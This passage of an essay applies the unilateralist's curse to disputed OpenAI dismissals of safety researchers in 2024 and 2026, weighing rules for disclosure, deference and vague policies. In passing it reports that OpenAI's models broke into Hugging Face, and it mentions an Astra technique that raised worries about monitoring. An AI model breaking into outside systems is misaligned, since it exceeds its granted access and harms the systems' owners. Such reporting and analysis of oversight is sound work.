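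Employees can partly average their estimates even under secrecy. Colleagues cleared to read the same file can usually discuss what it shows, and an employee can ask whether they trust the test without mentioning a possible disclosure. This would catch a misreading of the results, but the employee would not learn what those colleagues think a government or a rival lab would do with the results.

An imagined vote, the rule that counted against Ellsberg's leak, requires no one's cooperation, but it changes nothing for someone who has only their own estimate to go on. An employee who estimates the value of a release at +1 should expect its true value to be about +0.5, and should therefore expect most colleagues to favour it too. Every optimist would then imagine winning the vote. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the rule depends on optimists realising that they are unusually optimistic.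 For that, the employee needs some evidence of what colleagues think, such as months in which nobody has acted, and has to interpret it correctly, which is the reasoning the rule was supposed to avoid.

Their 2013 paper also suggests a way to take account of outsiders' views without telling them the secret. An employee can imagine people who already know what the file contains, and ask whether they would want it released in the real world, where others do not know. This helps separate curiosity from the public good, since people who had read about a dangerous technique might well prefer that nobody else did. However, the employee still has to supply all the imagined people's answers.

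The remaining rule is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if the curse would disappear once everyone did so. An employee bound by secrecy can often follow this rule by reporting to a regulator, who then decides on everyone's behalf.

Deferring to the lab's own management is less satisfactory. Bostrom and colleagues warn that the rule may sometimes favour biased procedures, and Armstrong gives an example in his 2016 reply to them. When critics challenged experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Armstrong argues that scientists developed these tools for ordinary research, and he sees no reason to think they can handle a small chance of disaster. A lab's internal review of its own alarming test may have the same weakness.

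Deference can also shift the curse from individuals to the institutions they defer to. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone obeys national law, the country that rates a risky project most highly is the most likely to permit it. Likewise, if all employees defer to their own employers, the lab with the most favourable view of a dangerous model will be the first to release it. Deference also strengthens whoever is already in charge. The 2013 paper gives the example of a mafia cartel that any one boss could destroy by withdrawing, and makes the point that society is better off if the bosses do not learn to hold back for the sake of the group.

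An employee who has good reason to distrust both the lab and the regulator can only discount their own judgement. This requires no one's permission and reveals nothing, but the employee has to estimate every number, including the size of their own errors. An overconfident employee will underestimate those errors and clear the threshold for disclosure too easily. It would be safer to write down the estimated value of disclosure, the likely error and the number of people able to act before calculating whether the disclosure meets the threshold.

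## Applying the test to two disputed dismissals at OpenAI

An employee can write those numbers down before acting, but an outsider judging the act afterwards usually has only two conflicting accounts. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, and around the start of October 2026 it dismissed three more for allegedly mishandling information. Four of the five have publicly disputed the reasons. No independent party has established which side is right, so an assessor has to apply the test to both versions.

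### The 2024 dismissals

The Information first reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. It cited one person with knowledge of the situation and said it was unclear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team and was an ally of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had joined a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

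Aschenbrenner later gave his side in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he describes two documents. One was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. He sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He says this was normal at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replies that OpenAI had already publicly announced a four-year planning horizon.

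The other document was a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or key technical secrets. He gave it to a few colleagues and leaders and then, after a serious security incident, to a couple of board members. He says OpenAI gave him an official warning for going to the board and later cited that warning as its reason for firing him instead of warning him again. He says the company also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the first document, and objected to his discussing policy with outsiders.

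An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure. The company's more detailed reasons are public mainly through his own account, and he had an interest in making them look weak. He did turn down almost $1 million in equity because he would not sign the exit agreement that came with it. That is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong about why OpenAI dismissed him.

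Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Too little is public about what he allegedly did for an outsider to apply the test to his case.

### The 2026 dismissals

*OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had parted ways with three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. According to the Wall Street Journal, they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had allowed to examine the incident.

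A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, that they had acted within "the working norms of the time". The letter and their posts on X give a separate account for each of them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
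| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, he removed sensitive details, and he kept his managers informed |

OpenAI answered the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three researchers' work and denied any retaliation.

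OpenAI added in a statement for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. If that is true, the researchers' explanations may answer only part of the accusation. But OpenAI has not said publicly which policies it believes they broke or what information it believes they mishandled. Korbak says the company gave him its reason only verbally and without specifics. METR declined to comment.

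Koch and two co-authors see the dismissals as proof that AI companies can't police themselves. They point out that Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" less than three weeks earlier. The contrast is awkward for OpenAI, but it is damning only if the company really dismissed the employees for legitimate contact with evaluators, which is disputed. Koch and his co-authors also campaign for whistleblowers, so they are not neutral in that dispute.

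By early December 2026, no lawsuit or outside review that might settle the matter had come to light.

### Running the test

The number of people who could have done what Aschenbrenner did depends on how one describes the act. Only people who had his brainstorming document could have passed it on, but most of the safety staff could have sent ideas to outside researchers, and he says they often did. If so, the fact that he did it is weak evidence about his judgement. In the normal-curve model, people who take a step that 84% of their colleagues would also take have overrated it by only 0.3 standard deviations on average. The unilateralist's curse is a worry about rare steps, and the same model gives an average of 3.3 standard deviations for a step that one colleague in 740 would take.

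His memo to the board is closer to that second kind, since several others had read it and none is known to have sent it on. But they may have held back because the memo was his.

N was probably small for much of what OpenAI objected to in 2026. Because of Korbak's post, few colleagues could have had the same conversations with METR. If Wang's account is right, N doesn't apply to her case, because opening an email by accident involves no estimate of the public good. On OpenAI's account, N would be the number of people who held whatever information the three mishandled, and outsiders can't count them without knowing what the information was.

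The three employees' judgements were probably correlated. Before any of them joined OpenAI, they had helped start a position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, the ability to check what an AI model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Wang coined the term "pacing", which the July statement adopted, and all three had posted on X in September about pacing or safety concerns. If they were too alarmed, or too relaxed about what they could share, it may have been for the same reasons. An assessor shouldn't treat the three dismissals, or the three denials, as independent evidence about whether there was misconduct.

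The same caution applies to Aschenbrenner's claim that a few dozen former colleagues all found his dismissal "insane". They had presumably heard his version, and people who agreed with OpenAI had less reason to tell him so. He also says in the interview that the AI world consists of the "same few people at the parties", including people from rival labs, so even opinions from different companies may share a source.

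In public, the staff and the company largely wanted the same thing. In the letter, staff asked OpenAI to embed outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning readable and let researchers talk openly with outside experts. The research leader "strongly" agreed in a memo. However, Balesni thinks OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). If he is right, the company's disapproval is not evidence that the researchers overrated the good they were doing. If OpenAI is right, both sides shared the goal, and the company may have seen a harm the researchers missed from loose handling of information.

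Agreement on broad goals can't show which of these versions is right, because two people can both want outside audits and still disagree about whether an auditor should see a particular file before the company's lawyers do.

None of the publicly described acts settled an outcome. Three outside researchers could comment on Aschenbrenner's document but couldn't carry out its ideas. The board members who received his memo apparently pressed management about security, so the memo had its effect through people whose job was to oversee management. METR reached its own conclusions about the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni's work on cross-company commitments needed several companies to agree. An assessor who accepted OpenAI's version would still have to ask what the recipients could do with the information. Giving a valuable training technique to an evaluator can't be undone, but it is much less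 decisive than publishing it.

### When the rules are unclear

The model assumes that people decide whether to act by estimating whether it would serve the public good. By the researchers' account, nobody faced that choice. They thought their work required what they did, and they describe no colleagues who had considered the same thing and decided against it. They may have been wrong about what OpenAI allowed, but the model concerns errors about the public good.

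The two sides disagree most directly about whether OpenAI's policies are clear. OpenAI says they are, but Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", because nothing like it had happened before. They ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess. Aschenbrenner defended himself similarly in 2024, by appealing to what people at the company normally did.

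Vague rules can produce something like the curse. Suppose 50 employees handle sensitive information under a vague policy, and each has a 5% chance of honestly reading it too loosely (the figures are invented). The chance that at least one breaks the rule is 92%, and the chance that three or more do is 46%. The employee with the most permissive reading breaks the rule first, just as the employee with the most optimistic estimate acts first in the model. If a clear policy reduced each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of three or more employees honestly breaking the rule would fall to about one in 50,000.

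Three well-meaning offenders would be unsurprising if the policies were vague. If the policies were clear, honest misreading is a poor explanation, and an assessor would have to look harder at whether the three knowingly broke the rules or OpenAI's charge is wrong. Colleagues who work closely together can share a misreading, which makes three honest offenders more likely than the calculation suggests. A misreading could also explain repeated violations, because someone who misreads a rule will keep breaking it until somebody objects.

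Discounting one's estimate of the public good doesn't correct this kind of error. An employee could apply the threshold for 73 people perfectly and still be wrong about whether an email to an evaluator needs approval. Deferring to the institution doesn't help either when its written rules, managers and habits conflict. The remedy is to ask, preferably in writing. Balesni says he checked with his managers and senior leaders supported his work, but this evidently did not protect him. Informal approval also leaves little for an outsider to examine later.

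OpenAI has since made some of its rules more explicit. In November 2026 it announced the programme that embeds assessors from four organisations, including METR. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but that has not happened. However, the assessors have less access than Altman's promise suggested. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one of the four organisations, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

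Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this.

The approval rule makes it easier for employees to know what is allowed. But someone without approval can't have a substantive talk with Apollo unless OpenAI knows about it, and an employee who is afraid of the company may go to a journalist instead. The rule also came weeks after the dismissals, so it doesn't show what OpenAI allowed in September.

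### Evidence that colleagues lack

Suppose that someone in Korbak's position did face the choice in the model, having learned something alarming from an investigation. Most colleagues would not have seen the evidence, so they would have done nothing whether or not it was alarming. That person could therefore infer little from their inaction about whether disclosure was wise.

Both sides in the 2026 dispute accept that safety staff know more than others. The letter says they "see risks before anyone else", and Riley reports that OpenAI said its safety teams have access to internal insights that require deep trust. The company offers this as a reason for strict rules, but it is equally a reason for those staff to give less weight to what uninformed colleagues do.

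In the earlier example of ten colleagues, everyone's errors were equally large, and the colleagues' judgement lowered the employee's best guess from +0.5 to −1. If the employee has evidence that halves their own errors, the same first estimate of +1 gives a best guess of +0.8 before they consider the colleagues' judgement. The next table shows how that guess changes when the same ten colleagues judge the release harmful.

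| Size of each colleague's typical error | Employee's revised estimate | Chance that the release does good |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the employee's | −0.4 | 11% |
| Four times the employee's | 0 | 50% |
| Eight times the employee's | +0.4 | 81% |

Being somewhat better informed than ten colleagues is therefore not enough to overrule them. The employee needs relevant evidence that the colleagues lack almost entirely. Reading the logs of the Hugging Face incident would help someone judge how dangerous the models are, but a colleague on the policy team might know far more about how a government would react to the logs.

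Employees close to an incident can misjudge it. The few people who have seen the private evidence tend to interpret it the same way, and spending weeks on an alarming case can make the danger look larger than it is. An employee in this position learns most from the others who have seen the same evidence, especially anyone who found it less worrying.

### A leak that may fit better

The strongest candidate for the curse is the disclosure that led to an article in The Information on September 1, 2026. The article was about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised worries about monitoring the model. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reports that the three dismissed researchers deny being the source. They say in the letter that they don't know who was, and that the article undermined their own effort to get several companies to limit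 the development of models that nobody can monitor.

If the source was an employee who wanted to warn the public, the case is close to what Bostrom and colleagues describe. Several people presumably knew about the technique. One of them spoke to a reporter, and at least three who shared the worry about monitoring thought the result was harmful. They may all have wanted the same thing and disagreed only about whether publicity would help.

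But the source's identity and motive are not public. The source could have been someone with a grudge, or someone who let a detail slip without weighing the consequences. The three also had a reason to stress the harm, because they were defending themselves against suspicion when they described it.

### What an assessor could conclude

If the researchers' accounts are right, the curse explains very little. Aschenbrenner and Balesni thought they were following normal practice, Korbak thought he was doing his job, and Wang says she made a mistake with an inbox. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board comes closest to a lone decision, but he gave it to people responsible for overseeing the company, who could ignore it. If OpenAI's account is right, the curse might apply to some of what Balesni, Korbak and Wang did in 2026, but a deliberate breach of policy would not be enough to show that. They must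 also have acted for the public good, on an estimate that others with the same information did not share.

The public facts don't show whether the dismissals were retaliatory or justified. It is suspicious that OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers and won't say what they did. But an employer can have proper reasons to keep the details of a misconduct case private, such as protecting other staff's privacy or sensitive information. An outside reviewer with access to the following records could settle much of the dispute without publishing them.

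| Missing evidence | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| The policies in force at the time, with the dates of any changes | Whether the rules were clear |
| What information each person shared or opened, and who received it | How many others could have done the same, and how much harm it could do |
| Messages in which managers approved or refused contact with outsiders | Whether anyone acted against instructions |
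| How OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things | Whether it applied its rules evenly |
| Whether colleagues with the same information considered sharing it and decided not to | Whether their restraint is evidence against the act |

OpenAI should already have most of the first four. The last bears most directly on the curse, but it may exist only in people's memories. If Korbak and colleagues are right, those people are now afraid to talk.
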